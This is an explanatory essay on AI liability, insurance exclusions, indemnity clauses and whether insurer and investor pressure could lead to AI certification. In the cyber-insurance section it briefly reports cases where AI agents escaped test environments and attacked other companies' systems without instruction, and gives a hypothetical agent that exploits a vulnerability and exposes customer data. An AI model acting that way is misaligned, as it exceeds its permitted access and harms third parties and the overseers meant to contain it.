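# Investor and insurer demands for advance indemnity, and how they could shape AI certification

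## Liability after harm and approval before release

Advance indemnity is a promise, made before a harm happens, to bear or limit another party's legal cost. A company can get one from a business partner through an indemnity clause, a contract term in which one party agrees to pay the other's losses from specified claims. It can also buy one from an insurer, or a legislature can write one into statute. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) seek such promises because people may sue them after an AI system causes harm, and their investors and insurers want to know in advance who will pay.

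One argument holds that lawmakers will respond to investors' and insurers' demands for advance indemnity by granting legal protection only to companies that hold a certificate. Regulation would then move from complaints after harm to approval before or during use, and the cost of approval would favour companies already established in the market.

A dispute in Texas over a surgical device illustrates how things work now. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine-learning software to its TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use to track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In the roughly three years the device had already been on sale, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100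 malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured. The figures come from a Reuters investigation, published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The reports are unconfirmed, and the counts are not adjusted for the number of operations that used the device.

Two patients suffered strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023, and each sued, alleging that the AI contributed. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the device. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The FDA reports often lack detail and do not establish cause, so they cannot settle whether the AI contributed. Both suits were still pending in February 2026, more than three and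 a half years after the earlier operation.

Under complaint-based regulation, a court or an official looks closely at what a company did only after someone gets hurt and sues, or reports the harm to an agency or a state attorney general. Certification-based regulation has an outside body examine the product or the company before release, or at intervals during use, and make a formal finding that it meets a set standard.

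Liability after harm and approval before release often operate together, but approval is only as useful as the testing behind it. The FDA authorises medical devices before sale, yet most AI devices reach the market without tests on patients, because their makers can cite an earlier device that had no AI in it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices under similar rules.

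### Forms of legal protection

A lawmaker who wants companies to accept such a check can offer protection from lawsuits in return. Lawyers call a rule of this kind a safe harbor: it protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets stated conditions, and holding a certificate can be one of them. Suppose the maker of a surgical device held a certificate and a patient sued. From weakest to strongest, the law could give the maker:

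- an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the maker proves the facts the defence rests on, for instance that the certificate was valid and the maker kept to its terms;
- a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes that the maker took reasonable care unless the patient proves otherwise;
- a liability cap, under which the maker can lose the case but pays no more than a fixed sum;
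- immunity, which bars the patient from suing at all, usually with narrow exceptions;
- government payment of claims, under which the state compensates the patient in the maker's place.

The ranking is rough, since a company that can prove its affirmative defence with a single document may be better off than one whose presumption of reasonable care a good expert witness can overturn. That presumption changes little in an ordinary negligence suit, where the patient already has to prove carelessness, unless the statute also demands stronger evidence to overcome it. A cap particularly appeals to investors because it sets a known maximum on an otherwise unknown loss. The order matters differently to patients, because immunity leaves the loss with them, while government payment moves it to taxpayers.

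### When lawsuits control risk well

The standard comparison of lawsuits with safety rules is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard Law School, named four factors that decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victim would sue, and what each system costs to run.

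In everyday accidents, the private party usually knows more about the risk than a regulator does. No agency knows how likely a particular tree is to fall on the neighbour's garage. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) makes the argument formally. In its model, a regulator who cannot see each party's risk has to set one standard for everybody, so low-risk parties spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. The regulator can know more when the risk is technical and one body can study it for all, provided it has the staff. Reuters reported that the FDA's key unit for assessing the safety of AI in medicine lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same standards as any other product.

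Victims often do not sue when a harm is hard to trace, slow to appear, or spread thinly over many people. Although the Texas strokes were immediate and severe, the parties still dispute whether the AI played any part in them. If a diagnostic tool missed slightly more tumours than a carefully designed one would, most of the people it harmed would never find out.

Lawsuits cost less to run than inspections because courts spend money only after a harm, while inspectors have to check everyone, including the many who would never have hurt anybody. Shavell (2012) also concluded that because courts look at so few cases, they should examine each in more detail than a regulator does. The 80% allegation is the sort of detail a lawsuit can uncover. A certifier would more likely set one accuracy figure in advance and apply it to every maker.

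### Why a firm with few assets takes too little care

Ability to pay matters most for the argument about certification, and it has a simple mathematical form. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of harm at that level of care, L the size of the loss and A the firm's assets. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x)·L. But a firm cannot pay out more than it has, so it minimises

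x + p(x)·min(L, A)

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when its assets (A) are less than the loss it could cause (L). In a hypothetical example, an AI product could cause a $10 million loss, and its maker can do no testing, basic testing or thorough testing. The firm is under strict liability, so it pays whenever its product causes harm.

| Spending on testing | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Cost to a firm with $1m | Cost to a firm with $3m | Cost to a firm with $10m |
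|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| $50,000 | 2% | $250,000 | $70,000 | $110,000 | $250,000 |
| $150,000 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $155,000 | $165,000 | $200,000 |

Thorough testing is best for society, but only the $10 million firm chooses it. The $3 million firm stops at basic testing, and the $1 million firm does none, though its product is just as dangerous. Shavell's formula also multiplies the expected payment by the probability that the victim sues. If only half of victims would sue, even the $10 million firm would choose basic testing.

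The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing. If a court treats thorough testing as proper care, $150,000 buys complete freedom from liability, and in this example thorough testing pays for any firm with more than $5 million. Under strict liability the threshold is about $6.7 million. Both figures are below the $10 million loss, so a firm need not be able to cover the whole harm before the threat of a lawsuit works on it. (The arithmetic ignores the fact that money spent on testing is no longer there to pay a judgment.)

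Insurance does not automatically solve this problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers an injurer with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. Because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the injurer would never have borne, the injurer may sensibly buy less cover or none. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but the effect then depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's care. If it can, and ties the premium to that care, the firm takes the right amount. If it cannot, the fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can easily verify safety equipment, but they have much more trouble observing how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. The way a company tests and monitors an AI system seems closer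 to the training than to the equipment. An insurer could get around this difficulty by relying on an outside audit it trusted.

Shavell also considered requiring parties to meet a safety standard before entering the activity, as mandatory certification does, and requiring them to hold a minimum level of assets. An asset requirement is crude because it can exclude owners who are willing to pay for the losses they are expected to cause. For example, a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but have expected losses of only $100,000, and a $2 million asset requirement would keep out owners who were willing to pay that $100,000. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) again argued that such rules can improve decisions about risk but can also shut out parties with few assets who ought to be in the market.

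### What a certificate can replace

Shavell concluded in 1983 that lawsuits and safety standards usually work best together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives a numerical example in which each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best one requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. When parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, liability alone works better than that standard, and the best policy combines liability with a lower standard of $70. Most parties then spend more than the minimum because they fear a judgment. When parties have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the threat is too weak to make anyone spend more than the minimum. The best standard is again $86.12, and adding liability gains nothing.

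Shavell noted that, as a general legal principle, meeting a regulation does not free a party from liability, and the case for using regulation and liability together depends on that principle. Giving certified firms full immunity would remove the riskier firms' reason to do more than the certificate requires. Society would lose a real benefit if those firms could have paid damages, but very little if they were already close to judgment-proof.

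### The proposed chain

The argument that investors' and insurers' demands will bring about AI certification has four steps:

1. AI harm is hard to insure, and insurers exclude some of it from their policies.
2. Investors and customers who cannot rely on insurance ask for legal protection instead.
3. Lawmakers ask for a certificate in return for the protection.
4. The certificate costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one, so the system favours incumbents.

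The invented example gives some support to the last step, even if the certificate costs nothing beyond the testing. If lawmakers offer immunity to any firm that tests thoroughly, the $10 million firm accepts and pays $150,000 instead of $200,000, a gain of $50,000 for testing it would have done anyway. The $3 million and $1 million firms decline because they already face only $110,000 and $50,000. If lawmakers then make the certificate compulsory and keep the immunity, the $3 million firm pays $40,000 more than before and the $1 million firm $100,000 more, while the $10 million firm keeps its gain.

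Part of the extra burden on smaller firms corrects an advantage they had at their victims' expense, although the rule looks written for incumbents. Expected harm from the $1 million firm falls from $500,000 to $50,000. The example also assumes that firms care only about average costs, but backers who fear a single ruinous judgment would pay more for protection than this calculation implies.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Insurers may learn to price AI risk and sell the cover. Investors may accept the risk, particularly if they invest in many companies and can lose no more than their stake in each. Customers may settle for an indemnity clause from the supplier, though a supplier with $1 million can pay at most $1 million. Lawmakers can require audits without granting legal protection in return, as they mostly have in recent AI laws, or grant protection without requiring a certificate.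 The cost of certification need not fall hardest on small firms if certifiers scale their fees and tests to the company's size or the product's danger.

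## How insurers price AI risk and why many exclude it

A liability premium has three parts: the claims an insurer expects to pay, its expenses, and a charge for the capital it holds against bad years. The capital charge best explains why insurers pull back from covering AI.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI, and each company has a 1% chance in any year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $10 million in total. It expects the same $10 million whether the losses have nothing to do with one another or all come from one fault in a model that every customer uses. The difference lies in how far a year's total can stray from the average, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. For n policies, each with a chance p of a loss of size L, the standard deviation is:

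- L × √(n × p × (1 − p)), or about $3.1 million, if the losses are unrelated;
- n × L × √(p × (1 − p)), or about $99.5 million, if one fault causes them all.

Correlated losses hit many policyholders at once from one cause. If one shared fault causes the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year, whereas claims from unrelated losses exceed $19 million less than once in 200 years.

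An insurer that wants to survive all but the worst year in 200 needs about $9 million beyond its expected claims in the first case and $990 million in the second. If the investors who supply that capital want a 10% return, and expenses come to $3,000 a policy, the premiums look like this:

| Part of the premium, per policy | Unrelated losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
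| Expenses | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Charge for capital | $900 | $99,000 |
| Total | $13,900 | $112,000 |

Few companies would pay $112,000 a year to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million. A large insurer could charge less, because the same capital also backs its car and storm policies, which are unlikely to have very large losses in the same year as its AI policies. Selling more AI policies would not help if one fault could affect them all, because the standard deviation would stay at about ten times expected claims. If losses were unrelated, it would fall from 31% of expected claims to about 3% with 100,000 policies.

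Real portfolios lie in between. Suppose nine-tenths of each company's risk is its own and one-tenth comes from the shared model. The standard deviation is about $31 million, ten times the figure for unrelated losses. If the insurer excludes only the shared fault, its expected claims fall by about $1 million and the standard deviation drops back to about $3 million. A narrow exclusion could therefore remove most of the need for extra capital and leave customers with most of their cover, provided the insurer can tell which losses came from the shared fault. Some cyber insurers are discussing exclusions aimed at a single model or platform that causes losses at many organisations, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

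### Could AI losses really strike together?

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, illustrates why insurers find AI hard to price with the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system on a production line. The system could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Liability policies usually cap the total an insurer pays for one customer in a year, which partly protects the insurer in this case. No such cap limits its total losses when the same fault affects hundreds of customers.

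Many firms build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A white paper by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at the same time. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by limiting how many buildings it covers on one stretch of coast. To limit its AI losses in the same way, it would need to know which models each customer relies on, including those inside software bought from other companies. Customers often do not tell their insurers this, and a July 2026 white paper by the cyber risk business Kynd, quoted in Insurance Times, describes the exposure as forming "one undeclared tool at a time".

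The largest estimate comes from a scenario in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), in which one severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The report is by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities. By comparison, the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict terrorism cover until governments stepped in. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), so it gains if companies take the danger seriously. But the report rates the risk of correlated losses as low for now, or manageable through exclusions, because most AI deployments are still narrow. That rating deserves more weight than the scenario because it runs against AIUC's commercial interest. The report expects the risk to grow quickly as companies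 come to depend on a few model providers.

Some people in the market expect AI claims to surface gradually across many kinds of policy, rather than in a single disaster, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026). This would be easier to survive than a $1 billion year, but liability claims often arrive years after the policy period, so an insurer can sell several more years of underpriced cover before it learns of the mistake.

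### Thin claims data and unsettled law

Even if losses are unrelated, the insurer in the example has to know that the chance of a claim is 1%. An insurer that watched 300 policies for a year without a claim could be 95% confident only that the annual chance was below about 1%. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Existing records also go out of date quickly. A claims history from customer-service chatbots is little help in estimating the risk from agents that can move money.

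Not knowing the rate has the same effect as a shared fault, because the insurer makes the same mistake on every policy. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, expected claims are still $10 million, but the standard deviation rises from $3.1 million to about $5.9 million. An insurer could charge everyone as if the chance were 1.5%. Customers who knew their risk was low would then drop out, and the premium would again be too low for the riskier customers who remained, a problem economists call adverse selection.

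Lawsuit counts are a poor substitute for claims data because they leave out how many suits succeed and what they cost, which insurers need to know. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The underlying data come from Testudo, a company that sells AI liability cover, according to an editor's note in Carrier Management. A few big awards matter more than the number of suits. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million.

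Insurers also face legal uncertainty because courts have not settled who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. In the US, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI when a man named Walters sued over a false ChatGPT statement that he had embezzled money. According to Insurance Insider, the early cases suggest that liability falls on the business that presents the AI's output as its own, while a developer that clearly discloses its model's limits has a better chance of avoiding it. But the Canadian decision binds no other court, and the American one came from a state trial court. A later ruling on either kind of company's liability could raise expected claims on thousands of policies at once.

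Even the biggest AI developers have struggled to buy as much insurance as they want, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026).

### The ISO exclusions

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Many insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Until recently the forms did not mention AI. A policy could cover an AI-related loss because nothing in it excluded the loss, which insurance lawyers call silent AI.

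ISO published six forms in July 2025 that let an insurer exclude losses from generative AI, with January 2026 as their starting date. They are endorsements, meaning pages that an insurer may add to a policy to change its terms, and using them is optional. Three of them account for nearly all the public discussion:

| Form | Where it applies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability policy | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
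| CG 40 48 | General liability policy | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, invasion of privacy and some claims over copied advertising ideas. CG 40 48 is the narrowest form. A company with this exclusion would have no cover if its chatbot defamed a customer, but the insurer would still pay if the chatbot's advice led to someone getting hurt. CG 40 47 removes cover for both. CG 35 08 matters to manufacturers and contractors, whose customers may be injured after a product has left the factory or a job has finished.

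All three exclusions apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, which makes them broader than they first appear. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for only one estimate on a job could find a later injury claim excluded. The law firm Lathrop GPM also warns that incidental use may be enough, and that buying the tool from an outside supplier may not avoid the exclusion. In policyholders' favor, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them in clear language. No leading case has yet tested the new forms, so it is uncertain which reading a judge would adopt.

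The definition of generative AI is also open to dispute. It covers a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. A chatbot clearly qualifies. Software that helps a surgeon track instruments, like the program in the Texas cases, predicts their positions and writes nothing, but a lawyer could argue that a predicted position is a response. One senior British underwriter told Insurance Insider that the forms do not effectively cover AI agents, the fastest-growing type of deployment in 2026. Insurers could therefore add the exclusion and still carry much of the risk that worries them.

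### Broader exclusions from individual insurers

Some insurers have gone further. The American insurer W.R. Berkley wrote what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for three kinds of policy: directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders; errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes that cost a client money; and fiduciary insurance, which protects the people who run employee benefit plans.

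Berkley's exclusion applies to any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Credit scoring and spam filtering probably fit that description, though neither is generative AI. According to Lathrop GPM, such absolute exclusions can also extend to a company's statements about its AI, weak internal controls over AI, and failure to notice that someone else's content was AI-generated.

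The last item could affect companies that use no AI. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee in Hong Kong transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million). If a listed company fell for a similar fraud and shareholders sued its directors, an insurer with an absolute exclusion could refuse to pay.

A company can also lose cover without any new exclusion. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by Fenwick, another law firm, describes insurers narrowing definitions and revising base forms, changes that a customer may notice only when it makes a claim. The paper finds the sharpest cuts in management policies such as D&O, while cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover. This can leave a gap that no one intended, because one AI failure might lead to a data breach, a product claim and a shareholder suit, and each insurer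 might exclude its own part.

### How many insurers have adopted the exclusions?

US insurers generally file new forms with state regulators before using them, so filings are the best public record of AI exclusions. Trades Coverage, a firm that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia through July 31, 2026, compared with none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and 3,955 applied to types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

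The count is of filings in individual states, so an insurer that files one form nationwide adds about 50 records. "In force" means only that the insurer is allowed to use the form. Rosanes (2026) wrongly describes the 2,369 filing records as policies in the headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The article also reports that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents.

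Insuraviews, which turns insurers' filings into searchable data, examined more than 40,000 forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. Big "I", a US association of independent insurance agents, published the findings in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's main policy runs out. Those insurers bear the largest losses, so it makes sense that they moved first. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28%. Regulators had rejected less than 1%, mostly for vague definitions or overly broad wording.

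Insurers have reasons to file exclusion forms they do not plan to use soon. In many states a filed form takes effect unless the regulator objects within a set time, so filing early starts that period sooner. An insurer may then apply the exclusion only to customers it considers risky. Big "I" calls such a form a "back-pocket tool".

Evidence on how often insurers use these exclusions is much weaker, and it points to less exclusion than the filings suggest. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In June 2026, Insurance Insider's sources said they did not often see the exclusions in use in the US. The London market had produced no equivalent forms, and the Lloyd's Market Association was waiting for its members to ask for them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI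 is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

Testudo's co-founder George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. Testudo had an interest in the prediction because it was about to sell cover for whatever those insurers excluded. The prediction has not come true, in large part because liability insurers have been competing for business, and a customer offered a policy with an AI exclusion can often find one without it.

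Insurers' treatment of AI differs by type of insurance. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from saying nothing about AI to either expressly covering it or excluding it completely. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of adding exclusions. In September 2026 Beazley, a British insurer, added an endorsement to its cyber policy that explains how the policy treats AI-related attacks, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). QBE, another large insurer, treats AI as amplifying ordinary cyber risk.

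Most cyber policies assume a security breach, which leaves a gap when an authorized AI agent causes the harm. For example, a company might give an agent access to its network to fix vulnerabilities, and the agent might exploit one and expose customer data. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without instruction. None of the cases caused reported damage, but insurers began reviewing their definitions of an attacker.

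The argument that insurers' withdrawal will drive companies to seek legal protection depends heavily on whether insurers use the exclusions they have filed. A company whose policy still covers AI by default has little reason to lobby for a safe harbor. It has more reason to worry about its next renewal, since the insurer may already have permission to add the exclusion.

### The silent cyber precedent

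Insurers faced a similar problem about twenty years ago, when they realised that ordinary property and liability policies could make them pay for hacking and data breaches they had never priced. They called this exposure "silent cyber". The worst example was NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that hit companies worldwide and brought claims under many kinds of policy at once. In 2019 Lloyd's of London issued a bulletin requiring insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses. Over several years, insurers added exclusions to the different types of insurance, and companies came to buy separate cyber policies. Insurers now collect about $15 billion a year in premiums for these policies worldwide.

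Lyons sees the same pattern repeating faster with AI, but there are good reasons to doubt that it will end the same way, or at least that it will do so as soon.

When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But according to Trades Coverage, no admitted insurer sells a replacement for the cover that the generative AI exclusions remove. An admitted insurer holds a state licence and files its forms with the regulator, and if it fails, a state fund usually pays at least part of its customers' claims. Some specialist cover exists outside that system, though a small contractor is less likely to find it.

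AI losses are also harder to isolate than cyber losses. A ransomware attack is a distinct event with a date, whereas AI output becomes part of a company's daily work, such as giving advice and hiring. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that for many existing risks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. An exclusion would then cause disputes without cleanly removing the exposure. The cyber exclusions led to disputes too, but an insurer could at least ask whether somebody had broken into a computer.

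### Exclusions as a normal stage

Many people in the industry think the exclusions are a sign of a market getting started. Lam argues that an insurer accepts a risk in return for a premium it considers adequate, and may refuse a customer altogether if it cannot exclude the part of the risk it does not understand. On this view, a general liability policy with an AI exclusion is better for the customer than no policy.

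Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of Chubb, takes a similar view. He says that insurers have dealt with emerging liabilities for 50 years and have "a pretty good template to follow" (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He expects clearer wording, exclusions and separate AI policies, along with pricing that distinguishes one customer's risk from another's. He also expects certification standards for the use of AI to help insurers decide whom to cover. Insuraviews predicts that some exclusions will be blanket, while others will restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit.

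Some of the separate cover already exists. Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla sell policies against specific AI failures, such as a model performing worse than promised, and some specialist insurers require an audit first. Testudo's policy covers bodily injury, property damage, defamation and copyright claims from AI output, much of what CG 40 47 excludes. Other insurers, including CFC, are adding AI cover to existing policies.

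The market is still tiny. Bill Pieroni of the insurance software company DXC projects that stand-alone AI policies will bring in $1 billion a year by 2029, about a fifteenth of what cyber insurance collects now. The market may well end up where the normal-stage view predicts, but cyber insurance took well over a decade to get there, and companies must renew their policies every year in the meantime.

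Specialist cover is also not yet available to everyone. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Testudo planned to insure companies that use other firms' AI, but not AI developers or companies that modify a general-purpose model to make their own product. Testudo reasoned that developers could already rely on technology E&O insurance. Fenwick reports that some insurers are now excluding AI errors from those policies.

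## What investors and customers ask for

When insurance does not cover a loss, the company that caused it pays, and its shareholders lose that amount. If the loss exceeds everything the company owns, the people it harmed bear the rest unless a government compensates them. Customers can also have to pay, because a victim may sue the business that used an AI system instead of the one that built it.

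Suppose an AI developer causes $5 billion of harm and has $300 million of insurance and $2 billion in assets. The table shows who bears the loss under ordinary liability and under two possible liability caps.

| Who bears the loss | No cap | Cap of $3 billion | Cap of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Shareholders | $2 billion | $2 billion | $700 million |
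| Victims | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $4 billion |

The $3 billion cap doesn't help the shareholders, because the company could pay only $2.3 billion anyway. The $1 billion cap saves them $1.3 billion that would otherwise go to the victims. Legal protection is worth most to the owners of companies that can pay a large judgment, so large developers have more reason than startups to ask for it.

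### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its uninsured risks to prospective shareholders in its *Form S-1* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It filed the form with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. By the third amendment, *S-1/A-3* of November 17, the planned offering was 825 million shares.

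Anthropic's IPO filing has about 94 pages on threats to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In one passage, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*) and that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

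These warnings are weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. People who buy a company's shares can sue if its registration statement leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers include even remote risks. But the warning about capacity is consistent with what insurance brokers say about developers.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic had also disclosed uncapped indemnities it had given, the rising cost of its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance had not fully paid for.

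An uncapped indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses with no fixed maximum, so it moves the risk of a very large judgment from that party to Anthropic's shareholders. The rise in D&O costs is harder to interpret, because premiums usually rise when a company is about to list its shares, whatever it sells, as it will soon have many more shareholders who could sue its leaders. But Fenwick found that insurers were cutting AI cover most sharply in management policies, so AI may explain part of the increase.

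The settlement is the best evidence of what happens when an uninsured loss occurs. A group of authors had brought a class action, and a federal judge in California gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025. Anthropic had raised about $32 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so paying the whole sum itself would have used less than 5% of that money. The settlement did not deter investors. Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that by the time of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

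A safety certificate would not have helped with this loss. The authors sued over copyright, and a certifier who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice has no reason to check who owns the books in its training data. The argument that investors' fear of lawsuits leads to safety certification assumes that they fear the harms a certifier would check for, but the biggest bill so far has been for copyright.

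Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and could pay for harms that would bankrupt almost any startup, but victims of a catastrophe could not count on all of that money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. If the company failed, victims would compete with its suppliers for whatever was left, and lenders with collateral would usually be paid before either.

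Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. This is not surprising, since a prospectus exists to inform people who may buy shares. The filing discusses harm to the public, but largely as something that could expose Anthropic to liability, regulatory costs and lost trust.

### OpenAI's cover and its talks about a captive

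A year before Anthropic's filing, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Dey, summarising the story for Reuters in October 2025, wrote that OpenAI had worked with the insurance broker Aon and obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source said the figure was significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. They were anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the report, but Aon's head of cyber risk, Kevin Kalinich, said on the record that insurers lack "enough capacity for (model) providers."

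Even the higher figure would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. It was 0.5% of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised by then. OpenAI had raised that money without insurance anywhere near the size of its potential losses.

OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The parent pays premiums to the captive, which keeps the money separate from the parent's other funds and uses it to pay claims. The main benefit is that managers cannot easily spend the reserve on something else. A captive can also buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against its largest losses, if a reinsurer will sell it.

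A captive insurer leaves the loss with the company's shareholders, since they own the captive. It also has no unrelated policies to share its capital, so it is in the same position as the insurer whose customers all rely on one faulty model. To be sure of covering a $1 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year, it would have to hold nearly $1 billion, which would cost about $99 million a year. OpenAI could afford that, but a company with $10 million in the bank could not.

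Neither a reserve nor a captive insurer requires a new law or an outside certificate. A company that can raise tens of billions of dollars could insure itself instead of asking legislators for protection, though this would be expensive.

### How an indemnity clause works

Customers of AI companies may get sued for copying if they publish AI-generated text or images, though they have no way to check what the developer used for training. Microsoft responded in 2023 by promising to defend paying customers of its Copilot products and pay any judgments against them. It then extended the promise to customers who build on its Azure OpenAI Service, saying it was answering their concerns about intellectual property claims. Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google made similar offers, and Anthropic followed near the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright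 Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

The clause in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows how such a promise works. Suppose a retailer pays for Claude and uses it to write a brochure, and a publisher sues the retailer, claiming the brochure copies one of its books.

1. The lawsuit must come from a third party and allege that the retailer's paid use of Claude, or the text Claude produced, violates an intellectual property right. The publisher's suit qualifies. A suit that objects to the data Anthropic used to train the model would qualify too.
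2. The retailer must have used Claude in the way the terms allow. According to JD Supra, Anthropic does not cover certain claims that arise from the customer's own prompts, from prohibited uses, or from wilful misconduct or breaking the law. If the retailer had pasted in a chapter of the book and asked for a close paraphrase, it would probably have to pay for itself.
3. If the claim passes those tests, Anthropic defends the retailer and pays the court's judgment. It also pays a settlement, but only one it has approved, so a retailer that settles on its own could lose its protection.
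4. The promise also runs the other way. ConductAtlas notes that the customer must cover claims against Anthropic that arise from the customer's data or its violations of Anthropic's policies.

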